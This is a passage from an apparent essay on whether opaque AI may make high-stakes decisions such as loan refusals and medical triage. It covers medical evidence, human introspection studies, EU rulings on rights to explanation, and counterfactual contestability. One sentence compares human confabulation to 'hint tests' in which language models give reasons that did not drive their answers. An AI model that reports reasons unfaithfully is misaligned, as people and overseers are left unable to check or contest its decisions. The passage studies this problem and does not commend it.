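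This reply is convincing for people who have a specific reason to challenge a decision. It does not show that every applicant needs a complete causal account, which current methods could not reliably provide. Vredenburgh says that when the stakes are high, an institution distributing harms or entitlements may not use an opaque procedure that gives people no chance to learn how to satisfy its rules. She treats credit as an entitlement when she discusses American law, so her view, read strictly, could prohibit the bank's model.

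Buijsman prefers to change what the model does. He describes a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without help from the AI. The company tells staff that these are complicated cases that need human attention, and it ends up paying a sizeable share of them. A bank could do the same by letting its model approve loans but never refuse them. An applicant the model did not approve would then get her reasons from an officer who had considered her file, and the officer's decision would not depend on an opaque score.

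The officer might still be influenced by knowing that the model had not approved the loan. She might also misreport her own reasons, as critics who see a double standard in the demand for explanations point out. The applicant could ask, too, why the model approved her neighbour in seconds while she waited three weeks for an officer. If she lost a house because of the delay, the bank would also owe her that answer, and the officer could not give it.

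## The view that reliable decisions can be justified without opening the model

The bank could defend its model by citing the model's record instead of explaining its decisions. An officer might tell the applicant that nobody knows how the model reached her score, but that it predicts repayment better than any loan officer the bank has employed. Several philosophers think such evidence can justify relying on an opaque system. Their best examples come from medicine, where doctors have long used treatments they could test but not explain.

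### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that reliable decisions can be justified without explaining how they were made. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that patients improved was enough to justify both prescriptions. London still values explanation where people know most of the relevant causes, as structural engineers do when they explain why a bridge will hold. Doctors' knowledge of causes is much patchier, so their explanations are often less reliable than the trial results they are supposed to explain.

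A convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. Researchers stopped another trial early, in which people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol, because these people were developing cancer and dying more often than the control group. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice" where causal knowledge is poor.

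He wants regulators to treat models somewhat like drugs, which they approve for particular conditions. Developers would have to validate a model for each task, using data from varied settings and trials against current practice, and hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. On this view, nothing was wrong with the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low risk, as long as doctors used it to estimate the risk for patients who receive the usual care. Using it to decide whom to send home would have been a mistake, because nobody had validated it for that task.

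That point is fair, but the case supports readable models more than London allows. The doctors found the asthma pattern by looking at the model. A trial that sent low-risk patients home would probably have revealed it too, but some asthma patients might have died first.

### What recent medical results add

London's argument depends on evidence that opaque systems do better than the alternatives. In January 2026 Gommers and colleagues published strong evidence in *The Lancet*, from a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. The researchers calculated these percentages by counting cancers that came to light before the next screening as missed. Such cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could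 be due to chance. The trial is therefore better evidence that AI helps radiologists find cancers than that it spares women later illness.

The trial also bears on an objection to London. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. If doctors ignore a system because they cannot understand it, its accuracy does not help patients. But the Swedish researchers measured radiologists' performance when using the AI, so the results already include the effect of any reluctance to trust it.

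*Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI's account of a study in *Science*, reports a much larger advantage in a less realistic setting. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials, and on 80% of more typical emergency cases, compared with 47%. These results are impressive, but no patient's health was at stake, and generalists would normally refer the hardest cases to specialists. London's own standard would still require a clinical trial, which these results give good reason to run.

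### Trusting a model as people trust experts

Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, extends the argument beyond medicine. A family may leave home because forecasters predict a hurricane, without knowing how forecasting works. Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they could not follow without years of training, and they are right to do so because medical boards check doctors' competence and can revoke their licences. Ross thinks people want transparency in AI mainly as a sign that a system is trustworthy. If institutions can establish trustworthiness in another way, using an opaque system may be permissible even when the stakes are high. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise argue that transparency is not the best way to achieve fairness, trustworthiness or the ability to contest decisions.

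Ross bases the conditions for using opaque AI on the philosopher John Hardwig's account of when laypeople should defer to experts. The conditions are that neither people nor transparent models already do the task on the scale required, no transparent model could do it as well, and nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available. The benefits must also be worth the risk of failure. Ross acknowledges that many existing uses of opaque AI may not meet these conditions. The bank's model probably doesn't, since interpretable models often predict about as well from financial records.

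The comparison with experts also has a weak point. A doctor's reasoning is opaque to her patients but not to other doctors, who can question it and who help decide whether she keeps her licence. Nobody can question a deep network's reasoning in this way, so whoever certifies it has to go by its results. Ross suggests building several models with different designs and different training data, and checking whether they agree. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. All three will be right 72.9% of the time and wrong 0.1% of the time, so when they agree, they will be wrong only once in 730 cases. But different banks' lending records may well share the same unfair patterns, and if all three models learned one of these, their agreement would add very little evidence that they were right.

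### Whether people can explain their own decisions

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2018) that critics of opaque AI expect more from machines than from people. A loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant within seconds of meeting him and later cite his income as the reason. Judges can give reasons for a sentence without being able to say how they settled on the weight of each factor. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's impression of whether a witness was honest, even though nobody can inspect how the judge formed it.

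Psychologists have tested how well people know why they made a choice. In 1977 Nisbett and Wilson described a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

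Nisbett and Wilson also had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and then name a detergent, among other things. The pairs doubled the rate at which students gave the intended answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. Students almost never cited the word pairs when explaining their answers, and said things like "My mother uses Tide." More troublingly, Latané and Darley had earlier found that people were less likely to help someone in distress when there were more witnesses, but persistently denied that the other people had influenced them.

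Johansson, Hall and colleagues went further in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005) by asking people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and then asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at once, and at most 26% including those they later said they had noticed. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had.

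These experiments resemble the hint tests on language models, but they don't show that people's reasons are usually false. Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and they concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics about introspection have misread the stocking study. A shopper might know that one pair seemed best to her without knowing why. Some of Johansson's participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen, so their real reasons had not entirely disappeared. A loan officer who spends an hour on a file has more to report than someone who glances at two photographs.

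### The double-standard argument

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill summarises the argument of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to be concerned that AI should be more transparent. Hill disputes the second premise, which seems the weaker of the two, because if applicants cannot find out what drives the decisions of either loan officers or models, they may have a complaint against both.

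Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to explanations, but they object to demands for an account of a model's inner workings. In 2018, for example, a British parliamentary committee advised delaying the use of neural networks for some purposes until thorough explanations were possible. People explain their actions in terms of beliefs and desires. If Mary stays in on Saturday because she is saving for a house, nobody expects her to describe her neurons. Zerilli and colleagues argue that an applicant likewise needs to know which factors counted most in a decision, or what would have changed it. They think the standard for explanations should depend on the stakes, not on whether a person or a machine decides, although they would accept a stricter standard for AI if AI could be made much more accurate and less discriminatory than people.

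This argument is persuasive about how much detail an applicant needs, but less so about whether the explanation is true, because the recommended short explanations are mostly post-hoc and may not reflect how the model made the decision. Johansson's participants also gave short, sensible reasons for choices that those reasons could not have produced. The human experiments are therefore a better argument for checking people's decisions more carefully than for accepting similar explanations from a bank's software.

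People seem to expect less explanation from each other than from AI. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute this to a mistaken belief that we understand how other people decide.

### The case for a stricter standard

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard with the example of a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. Its software relied heavily on one sensor for the plane's angle, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down. To help prevent another crash, investigators needed to know about the design. Saying that the system "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply and "decided" to correct it would not have helped. They add that engineers can study and change a program far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. They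 argue that this control makes people more responsible for what programs do, so people should by default hold programs to a higher standard.

The argument from control is good, but the aircraft example doesn't fit deep learning well, because engineers could trace the aircraft's fault to a design choice they understood. The bank's engineers can change any weight in their network but may not know which ones to change. A defender of reliability could also reply, correctly, that tests with a broken sensor would have exposed the fault, but someone looking at the design would have had an obvious reason to run those tests.

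Their other argument is that some networks do not have reasons that people could state. They imagine one that recognises dogs from 1,200 pixel values, and relies on a combination such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

No ordinary belief about dogs corresponds to this expression, and nobody can check whether a simpler description of it is faithful. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only an explanation of the design remains. That would not help the refused applicant much, because a list of calculations would not tell her whether the bank had treated her fairly. The argument works better as a reason to avoid such networks in lending than as a guide to explaining them.

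### Where nobody can measure reliability

Screening is an unusually favourable case for London's argument because researchers can follow up the women whose scans looked clear. A bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose it lends to 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 5,700 of them repay. The model was right about 92% of all applicants if 500 of the 4,000 refused would have repaid, but only 62% if 3,500 would have. The bank's records would be the same in both cases. Testing the model on held-out records does not solve this, because those records also come from people who got loans.

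The bank could find out by lending to 200 refused applicants chosen at random. If 50 repaid, it could estimate that about 1,000 of the 4,000 refused applicants would have repaid, and that the model was right about 87% of all applicants. The bank would also lose money on the 150 bad loans, and some of those borrowers would end up worse off. A bank that has not run such an experiment does not have the kind of evidence the Swedish researchers have.

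The kidney decision presents a deeper problem. A hospital can check a prediction that one patient will gain 15 years from the transplant and another eight. But if the second patient has waited three years longer, the hospital cannot tell from what happens to either patient afterwards who should have had the kidney. If it scores the chatbot by years of life gained, it assumes that waiting time doesn't count, and if it uses agreement with a panel of doctors instead, it measures whether the chatbot can predict their opinions. London's requirement to validate a model for a specific task cannot help until someone has decided what counts as doing the task correctly.

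Ross accepts that people must still make value judgements in particular cases and weigh benefits and drawbacks that have no common measure. The hospital could therefore use an opaque model to predict survival and let the committee decide how much survival should matter. This division of labour is sensible as long as the committee treats the prediction as one consideration among several and does not just approve whoever has the higher predicted survival.

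### From a good average to one decision

A model's success rate across a group does not settle an applicant's question about her own case. Suppose the bank's experiment finds that the model judges 94% of 10,000 applicants correctly, but only 60% of the 300 who missed payments while in hospital. It then judges about 95% of the others correctly, and the overall figure hides the problem. The bank could test this group separately, but only if someone thought to do so, and every applicant belongs to countless groups. The overall figure also does not show that anyone gave the applicant's file proper consideration, which Grant and colleagues think the bank owes her.

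Institutions can misuse even an accurate average. Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes nH Predict, a tool that a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth used to predict how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. According to an investigation the paper cites, managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the prediction. Patients lost cover for care that their own doctors considered necessary. Even if a tool correctly predicts the median stay for a certain kind of patient, half of those patients will need longer.

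The best answer to the objection about averages is that people often have good reason to choose the more reliable procedure before they know their own result. A radiologist who uses AI is more likely to find a cancer when a woman goes for screening. If the radiologist still misses hers, the hospital may be unable to explain why, but it can say that it used the method she would have had most reason to choose. The bank cannot so easily say this to the applicant, because it chose its cut-off to suit its own finances. She may lose a house if it wrongly refuses her, a much greater loss than the little interest the bank would forgo.

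## What the law requires and whether explanations help people challenge decisions

In the European Union, the law can require the bank to explain its decision to the refused applicant. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An institution may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, legislation authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Academics argued for years about whether those words gave people a right to an explanation, until a dispute over a phone contract largely settled the matter.

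### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns a mobile phone operator that refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a specialist in such assessments. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company argued in court that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her anything more, but it lost in October 2019.

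The company had given CK little information, and it was apparently false. The company said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score. The score suggested that her credit was very good, although the real assessment had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. CK could see that something was wrong because the score contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a false explanation that fitted the refusal, such as one based on her address, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

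CK then tried to have the 2019 judgment enforced. Vienna's city council refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing new. She challenged this in a Vienna court, which asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert said the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this.

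The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this was required by EU law. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria. It held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The Court reasoned that people cannot properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

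The Court held that a company does not meet this duty by handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. Nor does a complicated process excuse the company from explaining it. This is demanding for a bank that uses a deep network, because the bank has to describe in plain language something its own engineers may not understand.

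The Court suggested an easier way to comply. In a case like CK's, a national court could find it transparent and intelligible enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a bank can calculate without understanding its model. But the Court also requires the bank to tell the applicant which of her data it used, so the bank could not comply by telling her only that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

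The word "actually" seems to rule out an explanation that is plausible but doesn't reflect how the decision was made. The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to check the explanation herself, which was the purpose of the expert's list of scores. The Court did not say that she must. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would endanger a trade secret.

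This arrangement lets an authority outside the company compare the explanation with the real procedure, if it has the expertise. It will rarely help a person who receives a false but believable letter, because she is unlikely to start a dispute.

### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, refused CK a contract. A company that sells scores could therefore say that it makes no decisions, while its customers say that they don't know how it calculates the scores. The CJEU had dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. As Thomas Helbing recounts in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023*, a lender had refused credit to a consumer based on his SCHUFA score, and the consumer asked about the logic behind the score.

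The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and that people's legal protection would have a gap if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision (quoted in Law360, *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

The same reasoning seems to apply to a bank that uses its own model and has a loan officer sign the letters. If she follows the score almost every time, her signature does little to make the decision a human one. She is probably drawing strongly on the model if she overrules it in 1% of refusals, and probably not if she overrules it in 40%, but the ruling does not set a threshold.

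### Other rights to an explanation

Several other laws now entitle people to some account of automated decisions. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the two newer European laws, listed in the second and third rows of the table.

| Law | When it applies | What the person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | An institution decides solely by automated means, with legal or similarly significant effects | An explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied and, in most cases, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
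| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit check involves automated processing of personal data | Human intervention, a clear explanation that covers the logic and risks of the processing, a chance to give her view, and a review of the check and the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An institution bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights | An explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
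| UK GDPR, Article 22C | An institution makes a significant decision solely by automated means | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| US credit law | A lender refuses credit, with or without AI | The specific reasons for the refusal |

The Consumer Credit Directive is probably the most useful of these to a loan applicant in the EU. Its rules have applied since 20 November 2026 and cover any credit check that "involves" automated processing, so a bank cannot avoid them by having an officer make the final decision. The applicant can also demand a review, which helps her more than an explanation if the bank has made a mistake.

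Article 86 of the AI Act covers more kinds of decision, including recruitment and the pricing of life and health insurance. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer group BEUC, calls the right essential for accountability and redress. The right was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that date is now uncertain because Article 86 depends on the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the European Commission proposed postponing in November 2025.

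A bank could also satisfy the wording of Article 86 while explaining very little. It might tell an applicant that a model estimated her risk, that an officer considered the estimate along with her income, and that the estimate was decisive. This describes the model's role and the main elements of the decision, but she still would not know why the model rated her as it did. *An Uninterpretable Right* argues that legal rights to explanation are reassuring but misleading, because legal and machine reasoning are too different. That criticism is more convincing about the model's internal reasoning than about its role in the bank's procedure, which the bank can describe accurately.

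In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 22C to the UK's version of the GDPR. The article requires institutions to provide information about a decision, but British courts do not have to follow the CJEU's ruling in CK's case, so they may accept less detail.

American lenders have long had to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, note that the federal consumer finance regulator withdrew its guidance on the subject on 12 May 2025. The duty survived because it comes from legislation. They also report that a Colorado law, SB 26-189, will take effect on 1 January 2027.

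A lender with an opaque model will probably take the specific reasons it gives an applicant from a feature attribution. Hwang and colleagues found that two runs of SHAP on the same person can rank different features first. An honest lender could therefore comply with the law and still send an applicant different reasons than it would have sent the day before.

### The Uber fine

The largest GDPR fine for automated decisions was for a lack of human involvement, not a false explanation. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The French regulator, CNIL, worked with the Dutch authority and describes the case in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's systems temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human took part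 in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning.

Uber plans to appeal and says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The company considers the fine disproportionate, partly because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide income, so the small number of drivers did little to reduce it.

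Regulators can check fairly easily whether anybody reviewed a decision, for example from staff records. Showing that an explanation is unfaithful is much harder, because they would have to find out what the model did. Companies therefore have a strong reason to add a human reviewer and a weaker one to make their explanations faithful. The reviewer may have little control over the decision, as with the loan officer who has three minutes per file.

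The case also shows that information can help people challenge decisions if somebody helps them use it. A French human rights group complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020. Sterling reports that a Swiss organisation, PersonalData.io, had helped French drivers seek data about the algorithms that affected their work, and that this eventually led to the Dutch investigation. The process took six years, and the fine does not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to obtain compensation for them.

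### What a counterfactual can support

The CJEU wants explanations to help people contest decisions, and it suggested something like a counterfactual as one way to do this. Huang and Grote examine whether counterfactuals are suitable. They define *contestability* as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. The information has to show a serious enough possibility of error to justify a review, but it does not have to prove that the decision was wrong.

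They contrast contestability with *recourse*, which means helping someone get a better decision next time. A loan applicant who wants recourse accepts the refusal and asks what she should change. The bank has much the same aim, since it would like another reliable borrower. An applicant who contests the refusal thinks the bank made a mistake, and the bank may prefer that she not find it.

The two purposes also require different facts, so one counterfactual is unlikely to serve both. For recourse, the applicant needs to know about things she can change, such as her debts. To contest a refusal, she often needs to know about things she cannot change, such as her ethnicity, sex or age.

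Counterfactuals best support challenges on the ground of **discrimination**. Sometimes a counterfactual is enough on its own to justify demanding a review, as when a loan applicant would have got the loan had she been white. Other cases need more evidence. Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder, could have pointed out that a better personality test result would have got him an interview. But he would also have had to show that his disorder lowered his result and that the disorder did not affect his ability to do the job. He had reports from previous jobs to support the second point, but another applicant with the same counterfactual might not.

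Discrimination can also depend on a combination of features. A model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority when changing only her ethnicity to white or only her sex to male would not alter the decision, but changing both would. Testing ethnicity and sex separately would miss this. Two such features with two values each give three changes to test (2² − 1), and five give 31 (2⁵ − 1).

A bank can also leave ethnicity out of its model. It could then truthfully say that changing the applicant's ethnicity would make no difference, even if her postcode served as a substitute for it. She would have to ask about the postcode and then show how closely it follows ethnicity in her city.

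It is harder to establish that **a pattern does not fit the person**. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual is that he would not be at high risk if he ate animal products. This pattern is generally sensible, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and too little iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can challenge the prediction by arguing that the model is probably wrong about him, even if it is 95% accurate overall.

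To make that argument, he has to know about iron, anaemia and his own disorder, and the hospital has to give him the counterfactual about his diet instead of one about, say, sleep. The applicant who missed payments while she was in hospital is in a better position, because she will immediately know what to say if the bank tells her that she would have got the loan without the missed payments.

Counterfactuals are least useful for challenging a decision based on **errors in the record**. A bank's system refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. She will discover the error if the bank tells her that a ratio below 40% would have been enough and she knows that hers is 30%, but not if it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough. The bank could find such errors much more reliably by showing her its record and asking whether it is correct.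 The GDPR already gives her the right to see that data, as the CJEU pointed out in CK's case.

Huang and Grote's proposal to let people test changes for themselves needs a limit on the number of tests, because someone who ran enough of them might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information. People would also need help from a case worker, since they may not know which facts about themselves matter. Huang and Grote compare them to a patient who cannot think of anything that might explain her headaches until a doctor asks the right questions. This seems the right kind of help, but paying case workers removes much of the appeal of counterfactuals, which attracted institutions because a computer could produce them cheaply. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

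### Evidence that should reverse a decision

The applicant wants the bank to change its decision, not just review it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what evidence should lead the bank to do so, judged by its own principles. They first distinguish two ways a refusal can be mistaken.

Suppose the bank wants to lend to anyone whose chance of repayment is above 80%. Let p(x) be the true share of people with the applicant's recorded features, x, who repay. The model can only estimate p(x), so the bank lends if the estimate is above 80%.

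- If p(x) is 0.7 but this applicant would in fact have repaid, the refusal is *normatively incorrect*. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and she is one of them. But it followed its own rule correctly, because most banks have to accept some mistakes of this kind.
- If p(x) is 0.85 and the model estimated 0.7, the refusal is *epistemically incorrect*. On the evidence in her file, the bank's own rule required it to lend to her.

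Freiesleben and colleagues argue that counterfactuals, LIME and similar methods cannot establish either kind of mistake, even when combined with common sense. They can show only that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's case. For example, LIME might show that the model would have rated the applicant as safer if she had asked for a larger loan, with a 70% chance of repayment for £10,000 and 75% for £12,000. If larger loans are never safer, at least one of these estimates must be wrong. But the wrong one may be the 75%, in which case the bank was right to refuse her.

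They propose three kinds of evidence that would justify reversing a decision:

- *Predictive multiplicity*: other models with equally good support disagree about the person. If half of them would approve the applicant, the bank's evidence does not favour refusing her.
- *Incorrect feature values*: the bank's information about her is wrong, and the correct information would have led to a different decision.
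- *Neglected overruling evidence*: a fact that the model did not consider would overturn the decision. It might be a hospital letter that explains the missed payments.

This is stricter than Huang and Grote's account, but the two are compatible, because an odd counterfactual may justify a review without justifying a reversal. Yaojun's case fits both accounts. He learns from the counterfactual that his diet mattered, but it is his diagnosis that undermines the prediction and counts as neglected overruling evidence.

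Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law already gives people some rights to these kinds of evidence. The applicant can correct her record and supply the hospital letter. She cannot find out on her own whether other models would have approved her, because only the bank has the data to train them. The bank may also be reluctant to check, because if many models fit the data equally well, as Rudin argues, many refusals could depend on which one it happened to choose.

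SmarterArticles reports that a systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that the literature meant to connect law with explainable AI mostly fails to do so. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), by Łukasz Górski, concludes that technical explanations do not serve consumers refused credit, and that lenders should justify their decisions legally instead.

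Górski is right that an applicant usually wants a justification, but a lender could write one without knowing what its model had done. Under the ruling in CK's case, the lender would still have to explain to the applicant the procedure it actually applied.

### Explanations that discourage appeals

Explanations may also make people less likely to challenge a decision. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives the main results of a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group read an explanation of how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and a third read no explanation.

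Explanations raised participants' confidence that the process was reliable from 2.82 to 4.22 on a seven-point scale, and their emotional trust in it from 2.72 to 3.60. They also reduced the intention to appeal, which averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy. Fewer appeals could be a benefit, since hopeless ones take time and money. But explaining a ruling does not make it more correct, and someone who wrongly loses may need to appeal to put it right. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and explanations reduce the share who appeal from 60% to 50% in both groups. There will be 90 fewer appeals from people who deserved to lose and 10 fewer from people who deserved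 to win.

A good explanation would persuade people with weak cases to accept the ruling and show people with strong cases what had gone wrong. The published averages do not separate sound rulings from unsound ones, so they cannot show whether the explanations did this. The court cases were also imaginary, and people who had really lost a home or custody of a child might be harder to reassure.

The rise in trust is more worrying in one respect because the setting was imaginary. There was no real ruling for the explanations to describe faithfully, and participants had no way to check them, yet the explanations still increased trust in the process. According to the researchers, they did so mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect. A courteous letter that gave the wrong reasons might therefore increase trust about as much.

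*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) warned that institutions could choose the content and presentation of an explanation to discourage people from contesting a decision. They could do this without intending to deceive anyone. A bank that tested several versions of its refusal letter and kept the one that drew the fewest complaints could end up with the most reassuring explanation, whether or not it was true.
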